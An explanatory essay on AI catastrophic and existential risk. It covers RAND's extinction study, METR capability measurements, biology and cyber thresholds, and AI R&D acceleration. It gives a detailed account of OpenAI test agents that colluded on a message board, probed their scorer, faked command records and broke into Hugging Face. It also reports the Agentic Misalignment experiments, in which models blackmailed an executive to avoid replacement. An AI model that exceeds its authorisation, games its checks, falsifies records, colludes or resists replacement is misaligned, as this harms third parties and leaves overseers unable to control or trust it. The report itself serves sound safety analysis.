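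This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system disobeying. A firm that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on human officials falls behind its rivals. Changes in one area also make changes in the others harder to resist. Companies that depend less on people can spend their money on shaping politics and culture, and new laws and attitudes can then speed up the replacement of people. By the time voters want to reverse course, they may have little bargaining power left. This would count as an existential risk under the definition that includes permanent loss of control over human affairs, even if everyone lived comfortably.

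Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that are funded by oil revenue and so can neglect their citizens. The comparison gives their argument only limited support. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it already had strong institutions. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that reliance on oil and minerals does not generally promote dictatorship over the long run.

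Pensioners are another awkward case. Most do no paid work, yet they have a great deal of political influence because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still depend on human workers and officials, so their experience may not carry over to a country that doesn't. Another objection is that if AI systems did what their users wanted, people could ask them for warnings and for help in defending their interests. That would make people better informed, but it might not solve the problem of competition, because a firm or country that sees the danger can still lose by holding back alone.

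Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace people in most kinds of work, which today's systems can't do. So it is still a danger from future systems, although they wouldn't have to be superintelligent. Kasirzadeh's argument is the larger challenge to the middle position, because the harms she starts from already exist. If she is right, a government that follows Brookings' advice and deals with urgent harms first will also reduce existential risk. The same policy would do much less about the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which each AI system might work exactly as its buyer intended.

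## What today's systems can do towards a catastrophe

Whether present AI could end humanity depends partly on how hard it is to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND studied this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to find one. For nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet, they asked what it would take to leave no survivors, but they didn't estimate probabilities. Vermeer writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American) that pandemics and nuclear war are more real to him than AI doom.

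Nuclear war looked the least likely to cause human extinction. The world has about 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to reach them all. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would put less soot into the air than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs did. Billions of people might still die, which would be a catastrophe in the sense used here.

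The hardest part of causing human extinction with a pathogen is killing the last fraction of a per cent of people. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, which is plenty to start again. To cause extinction, it would also have to reach remote islands and people who had isolated themselves after hearing the news. An attacker would probably have to hunt down the survivors by other means.

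The third route is to heat the planet with industrial gases that trap thousands of times as much heat per tonne as carbon dioxide. Some of these gases stay in the air for thousands of years. Sulphur hexafluoride is one of the strongest, and the world releases roughly 9,000 tonnes of it a year. By a rough calculation, heating the planet by five degrees with this gas alone would take hundreds of millions of tonnes. Somebody would have to build a huge chemical industry without anyone stopping it.

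Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would have to do four things to cause extinction by any of these routes: aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems (such as missile launchers or chemical plants), get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. They thought people could plausibly build an AI capable of all four, perhaps unintentionally, so they couldn't rule extinction out.

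A passage quoted by the news site The Sociable adds that extinction would not be plausible by any of the three routes unless somebody deliberately tried to cause it. It also warns that an attacker might combine methods, so that the pathogen would not need to be as lethal.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected to RAND's starting point. It argued that once an AI has taken control from people, it doesn't need to hurry or use exotic weapons, since past genocides used simple ones. This is a fair objection to treating the three routes as a complete list, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is the hardest step. The RAND study is most useful as a list of abilities to look for, and researchers have measured some of them.

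### The Bath and Darmstadt study

In August 2024 the University of Bath announced that AI posed "no existential threat to humanity". The announcement publicised *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), by Sheng Lu and colleagues at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt.

The study was about the fear that a larger model might unexpectedly turn out to be good at planning or deception. This could happen if such abilities are emergent. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) had called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

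Lu and colleagues suspected a more ordinary explanation, in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the prompt without any change to its parameters. For example, if a prompt contains three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a language model will often supply the French for it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, notes that in-context learning needn't involve any sudden jump as models grow.

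To separate the two explanations, Lu and colleagues tested models with and without examples in the prompt, and with and without instruction tuning, which is extra training on following instructions. They ran over 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, including logical deduction, arithmetic and proverbs. The models ranged from 60 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Without examples or instruction tuning, nearly all the supposedly emergent abilities disappeared. The main exceptions were a grammar test with made-up words, which requires a feel for language, and a quiz on Hindu mythology, which requires a good memory. They argued that instruction tuning works by letting a model use in-context learning without being shown examples, and found no evidence that reasoning had emerged.

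The university's headline claimed much more than this. Iryna Gurevych, who led the Darmstadt part of the research, said at the time that the results did not mean AI was no threat at all.

Since GPT-3 came out in 2020, developers have rewarded models for solving problems, which changes the parameters themselves, and have turned models into agents. The study tested neither change. Its explanation is also less reassuring than it sounds, because anyone who can write good instructions can use an ability that depends on them, and agents write many of their own instructions. The study is still a good reason not to read a jump in a test score as a sign of hidden scheming.

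### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known measure of current AI ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

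*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of METR's hardest tasks.

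METR has changed its tasks and methods as models improved. In January METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and most results stayed within the old margins of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the estimates of how long the tasks take people. Changing how these estimates were handled moved the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. A 12-hour horizon, for example, could become about 5 or 28 hours.

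Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass, and in one case it extracted source code that gave away the answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and the horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

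A system with a 12-hour horizon is also unreliable on 12-hour tasks. If a plan required ten such tasks in a row, each with an even chance of success and no second attempts, it would succeed about one time in a thousand. This matters less in programming, where a failed test does little harm and the agent can try again. Someone secretly preparing an attack gets fewer retries, because a failure may expose the plan.

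Another reason for caution is that the tasks in these tests have clear answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's results on a harder set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the set included longer and more open-ended work. One task was to design new tests for AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

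Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is wider still in real jobs, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle in practice with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. This evidence is valuable because nobody designed the work to be easy to mark. But it may understate progress if people give better models harder and vaguer jobs. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, where METR has found the clearest signs of acceleration.

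### Help with biological weapons

Of RAND's three routes, an engineered pathogen is the one where a chatbot's advice could matter most. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, reports the best experiment on this. From June to August 2025, they had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet and AI models or the internet alone.

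About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with about five of the others (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. None of the differences was statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues' result is a useful correction to written tests, on which models had already done very well, because a person can know every step and still contaminate the cells. But so few people finished that the trial couldn't detect moderate effects. By a rough calculation of the margin of error, the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate. The volunteers were also novices, so the trial provides little evidence about how much AI could help a trained virologist. The models tested are now more than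 a year old, and no comparable published trial seems to have used 2026 models.

For those models, the main evidence is what their makers report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model, uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the job of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It made the same judgment in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released three weeks later and shared several of the weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1 reaching CB-2.

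These thresholds roughly match the difference between catastrophic and existential risk. Smallpox, about the worst known candidate, killed around 30 per cent of the people it infected. Someone who released a known pathogen could kill a great many people without coming close to causing human extinction. RAND's scenario needs something far more lethal than anything in nature, and making it would take the kind of expertise that Anthropic says its models can't yet replace.

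CB-1 is serious enough that Anthropic blocks many biology questions. The blocks are a compromise, because vaccine research and weapons research overlap. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut the number of blocks by about 85 per cent in August, after too many harmless questions had been blocked, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

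Some users try to get around such rules. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes a scientist who used Claude in May while preparing a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The scientist wanted mutations that would help the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system, and Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. Anthropic banned the accounts linked to this and similar cases, but it couldn't always tell weapons research from medical research and may have missed other cases.

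### Breaking into computers and spreading

In most takeover scenarios, an AI would need access to other people's computers. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety rules. The 2025 version of those rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, defined that level as the ability to find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

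Not every developer rates its leading model at this level. Anthropic reports in its card for Opus 5.5 that it found no sign the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. But the companies use different tests and definitions, so their ratings can't be used to rank the models.

A model that could break into a hospital network or a power company could do enormous damage. It would still be far from meeting RAND's second requirement, because controlling a company's computers is different from controlling missiles or running a chemical plant against the wishes of its staff. To launch a nuclear weapon, a hacker would also have to get past people and separate networks. The more direct worry is that an AI could use stolen access to get money and computing power, then copy itself to places where its owners couldn't delete it.

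The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models have the skills needed for such an escape. *RepliBench* (2025) splits self-replication into 20 kinds of task, such as renting servers, copying a model's parameters from a poorly secured computer and keeping the copies running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20 kinds, and on the hardest versions of nine. It had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.

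The scores were generous in one way, because a model needed only one success in ten attempts, and a real escape might not allow nine failures. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now a very old model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 described success rates above 60 per cent on simpler replication tests, up from about 5 per cent in 2023. AISI still thought models were unlikely to manage the whole process in the real world, but fresh tests are needed to establish whether that holds in late 2026.

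### AI that speeds up AI research

Even if today's models lack the abilities on RAND's list, they might help to build models that have them. In the autumn of 2026, the evidence changed most on this point.

In September Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Days later, the card for Opus 5.5 called the model "far from substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers, and reported no sustained twofold acceleration that the company could attribute to AI.

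The two statements are more compatible than they seem. If Claude finished 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The share of work that an AI leads is therefore a poor guide to how much it speeds up the whole. It is better evidence of the trend, since a rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is very fast.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and said that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a small staff survey whose results gave little evidence either way. In September, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks before its release, with ten working days of access. Anthropic described the outside tests as consistent with its own view.

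METR then spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The findings below come from extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by a blogger who expects advanced AI to go badly. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

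The published figures are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has reached the twofold acceleration it denied in September. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years' progress into one, and plans to tighten security when it gets there. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has probably crossed that threshold. Rodriguez also reports METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of the speed-up comes from AI. On a simple reading, AI would then account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so AI alone would make research 1.8 times as fast as before, just short of the threshold. The September card also covered an earlier period, and the word "sustained" leaves some room for judgement.

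Staff reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would without AI. Such reports are hard to interpret, but this one doesn't necessarily conflict with the twofold figure. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55 per cent of the work and no faster at the rest, the overall pace would double. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that an eightfold rise in its lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

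The main weakness of METR's study is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this drawback in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could show rivals how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

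Doubling the pace of research falls short of an intelligence explosion. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw signs that this might change soon.

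A smaller experiment suggests what today's systems still lack. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six AI models tried to improve an already highly tuned version, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. People would have needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent. The agents were good value for small improvements but fell behind people as budgets grew, and many of their ideas weren't very original. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the results are better evidence of what was hard for AI in mid-2026 than of its limits today.

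### Where safeguards matter

No present AI could kill everyone and keep running on its own, because people still operate the power stations and chip factories it needs. This is the best-supported part of the case that AI is not an existential threat. It holds regardless of a model's test scores or how well its safeguards work, and would take years of building to change. The case that a present model can't design a pathogen capable of causing extinction is also fairly good, but it rests more on developers' own judgements.

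Claims that today's AI can't help cause a catastrophe are much weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their best models have dangerous abilities in biology and cyberattacks, and they rely on blocks, monitoring and restricted access to keep those abilities from the wrong people. Those protections work only while the company keeps running them. Tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. Someone who stole its parameters could run it without those safeguards.

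Other reassurances concern conditions that nobody has tested properly. The biology trial used novices, and most published tests involve one model working for hours rather than thousands of agents working for months. RAND's study didn't examine scenarios in which humanity permanently loses control but survives. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

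The most capable systems may also be unreleased. METR found that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were internal, and that their training runs ended between July and October 2026. A company that says its newest public model falls short of a threshold may already be using a better one.

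## Whether AI agents stay under their makers' control

The tool view assumes a tool does what its user directs. The best evidence on whether AI agents do so comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

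### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The agents were told to use only that flaw and that they would fail if they used any other method. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its public products to see what the models could do without them. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

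Many of the tasks were probably impossible, because the specified flaw didn't lead to the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Stuck agents started looking for other ways to pass, and on 8 July some began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

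The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task, and they could have simply submitted it, because OpenAI hadn't set up a check on how they obtained it. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues think this was the main reason for the attack, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records, although an AI did this count and the investigators had no time to check it carefully.

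OpenAI's report shows how much had already happened before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents leave notes for each other on the shared service |
| 26 May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The service crashes, and OpenAI finds that agents had taken control of it |
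| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI system |
| 19–20 July | An alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems leads it to the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in.

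The agents gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and copied some private code and data. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI stopped the tests and, by 25 July, all training and use of the research model.

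Other cases soon came out. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, OpenAI described six more instances of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to The Indian Express's *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

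### A failure of alignment

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and the investigators found that they had mostly understood the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but went ahead because "task impossible, peers doing it". One agent refused to take part. During the break-in, another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would be social engineering. An automated search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did.

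Cotra drew alarming conclusions from this in a personal essay. She found hundreds of agents dividing up the work, where she had expected a few that had each escaped separately. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help the others. Agents also tried to falsify their own records, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they had faked the record of a command, though only in small and obvious tests. In the typical cheating known six months earlier, a single agent might edit a test so that its program passed. Cotra thinks this incident was more than halfway from that kind of cheating to an AI takeover.

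Cotra's takeover scenario would start inside an AI company. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation there within six months, which is a much smaller claim than predicting a takeover in that time. The hidden agents could then interfere with the systems meant to detect them and draw in newer, more capable models. If the company handed over more and more of its work to AI, the agents might come to control how it built its next models. By then, governments might depend on those models too. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, worries that AI systems may be both much faster than people and better at coordinating.

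OpenAI's findings about training are the strongest support for this reading. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, on a website that had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time anyway, and was rewarded for it. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. As with the program that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin, training reinforced whatever had earned the reward. Developers who train models on longer and harder tasks may therefore get more of this behaviour unless they notice it and stop rewarding it.

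"More than halfway" is harder to assess because nobody has a way to measure how close agents are to a takeover. Surviving a determined attempt to remove them might be far harder for agents than anything they did in July. These agents misjudged how they would be scored, made confident but wrong predictions about system resets, and crashed several of their own runs. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait.

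Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* argues that it "borders on research malpractice" to use selected clips of written reasoning to suggest a unified entity with malicious intent. He thinks the reasoning is more likely an after-the-fact justification of the model's outputs, built from clichés in its training data. This is a good reason to be wary of the agents' talk of "sacrifice" and "the collective". OpenAI also offers a simpler explanation for the agents' helpfulness: it trains models to work together through an official tool, and the habit seems to have carried over. But neither point changes what the agents did, including their attack on a company.

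The investigation had other weaknesses. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. Because the transcripts were long, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, although some of the agents in the attack ran on that model. They noticed it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get.

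### A failure of security

Many people who work in computer security saw a much more familiar problem, a company that hadn't taken basic precautions. The dates in the table support this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of the shared service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered.

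OpenAI's follow-up work also supports this reading. The company measured how often models broke into systems outside their task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its ordinary products. A hundredfold drop in July would have left about seven attackers instead of 700, which might have been too few to keep a message board going. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both results come from the company whose precautions failed, and it describes the experiments as preliminary.

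A Hugging Face engineer who helped write the company's account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Newport rejects the idea that more powerful AI inevitably leads to such incidents, arguing that most systems that match or beat people at a task are predictable and controllable. In Agenda Magasin's *Forvrengt intelligens på KI-fronten* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu compares AI to a car with an impressive engine that nobody has made sure can steer or brake.

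*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. He used it for accidents in which several small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw, as at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow thought even careful operators of very complex systems would have such accidents. The foundation draws a lesson from the Morris worm. The experts who stopped it mostly knew each other, but their informal network couldn't grow with the internet, and it took about 15 years to build institutions that strangers could trust. AI companies may not have that long if agents keep improving at their present rate.

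Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to, since an ordinary payroll program wouldn't try to leave a badly protected server. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, so a company that had installed every available update could still have had this problem. To prevent it, the company would have needed several independent barriers and staff who acted when one failed.

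### Narayanan and Kapoor's revised view

Narayanan and Kapoor tried to combine the two readings in a September essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They agree with the security specialists that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but they don't think these decades-old methods will be enough for more capable agents. They now describe control as an unsolved problem, a considerable change from their earlier confidence that AI could be controlled without alignment.

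Narayanan and Kapoor still think companies would do more good by spending an extra dollar on control than on alignment. They want more research into controlling capable agents, tools that put existing research into practice, and changes in how companies are run so that staff use those tools. They also want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. Criminals who run their own agents won't restrain them, so Narayanan and Kapoor also want potential victims to have better defences.

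They say they got three things wrong. Their 2025 essay was mainly about what happens once people use a model widely, so they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing it. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how unevenly AI improves, and so underestimated how quickly it could get better at hacking.

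The first two mistakes are connected. Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to punish careless companies, but the model behind most of the July attack wasn't for sale, so customers couldn't refuse to buy it. Competition may even have made OpenAI less careful, because a company that pauses its tests gives its rivals time to catch up.

Narayanan and Kapoor think their prediction that AI failures would come gradually has held up. The agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reaction was fierce even though the harm was small. For Narayanan and Kapoor, whether companies now change their behaviour is a test of their framework.

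The record from May to July looks gradual, with small failures before the big one. But early warnings are only useful if somebody acts on them, and the company saw several of those failures and carried on. We also only know about the failures that somebody noticed, so we can't tell how many others there were.

### What would favour one reading over another

The disagreement is mostly about what later models will do. If poor security was the main problem, isolation and monitoring should keep incidents rare even as models improve. If the problem is alignment and it grows with capability, agents should try to escape more often, or hide their attempts better, even where the barriers hold. To find out, a company would have to count failed attempts as well as escapes, because a failed attempt has no victim who would report it.

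OpenAI could also test Cotra's fears by no longer rewarding the kinds of cheating it has found and seeing whether its next model still probes its surroundings. Those fears would look exaggerated if the habit disappeared and didn't come back in more capable models, but much more reasonable if the model only learned to cheat in ways that the reviewers missed. Clear cases of agents deceiving people to protect a long-term plan would also be stronger evidence for Cotra's fears than many more cases of agents trying to fool a scorer.

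The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks such investigations should answer, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs produced the behaviour. The terms OpenAI and the investigators agreed on in July excluded both questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be stronger if good controls worked for each new generation of models but companies had to keep improving them, and weaker if models began to defeat well-designed and well-run controls. The events of July can't settle the question, because OpenAI had neither designed nor run its controls well. The six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September would be more informative if we knew which happened after it had made repairs.

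The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes graded warning levels, in which signs seen only in research or controlled tests rank below isolated incidents in systems people use. The July incident fits neither description well, because it began in a controlled test but its victim was a real company.

### Experiments on conflicting goals

Researchers can also set up a conflict deliberately. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, gave 16 models from several companies access to email at a fictional firm. In the best-known version, the model's assigned goal was to promote American competitiveness. It then read emails showing that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

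Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The models didn't resort to blackmail when they faced neither a conflict of goals nor a threat of replacement. In one comparison, explicit instructions not to use personal information as leverage cut the rate from 96 per cent to 37.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticised research of this kind in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare it to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace thought a chimpanzee called Nim was forming sentences, until he studied the videotapes and found that Nim was largely copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on AI "scheming", such as relying on striking anecdotes, leaving out comparison conditions and describing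 models in words that presuppose human intentions. They also say some experimenters practically invite the bad behaviour, for instance by telling a model to pursue its goal at all costs. They don't rule out that AI could scheme, but they want better experiments.

Lynch and colleagues included comparison conditions, but their story is certainly contrived. It leaves the model very few options and gives it material for blackmail. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it concluded it was in a test. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the model were just playing a part in an obvious drama, as long as its written conclusions reflect what drove its behaviour.

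Part of Summerfield's criticism doesn't apply to the July incident, because nobody designed it to produce misbehaviour and the models involved were from 2026. But it was still a test, with impossible tasks and weakened safeguards, and the quotations that got the most attention are anecdotes. OpenAI's follow-up experiment is closer to what the critics want, because OpenAI changed the models' instructions and surrounding software and measured the difference. But a hundredfold drop could be from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, and a company running a million agents would need to know which.

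### What the word "tool" still describes

The July agents can still fairly be called tools in the sense that OpenAI owned them and is responsible for what they did. They also depended on OpenAI's computers, and its staff could shut them down once they understood what was happening. The agents clearly acted outside what OpenAI had authorised, but it is less clear that nobody could readily have stopped them, because for most of that time the people with the power to do so didn't know they needed to.

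Calling an agent a "tool" is a much less reliable way to predict how it will behave. The Morris worm at least obeyed the rules its author had written. The agents in July had clear instructions in plain English, referred to them in their reasoning and broke them anyway. They ran on models whose training had sometimes rewarded getting round obstacles, and many had tasks they couldn't complete in any permitted way. This can explain what they did without crediting them with minds, and they were far from superintelligent.

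## Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Some critics think warnings of extinction do damage, because people who worry about the end of humanity neglect the harm AI already causes. This objection has little to do with how the July agents behaved or what later models will do.

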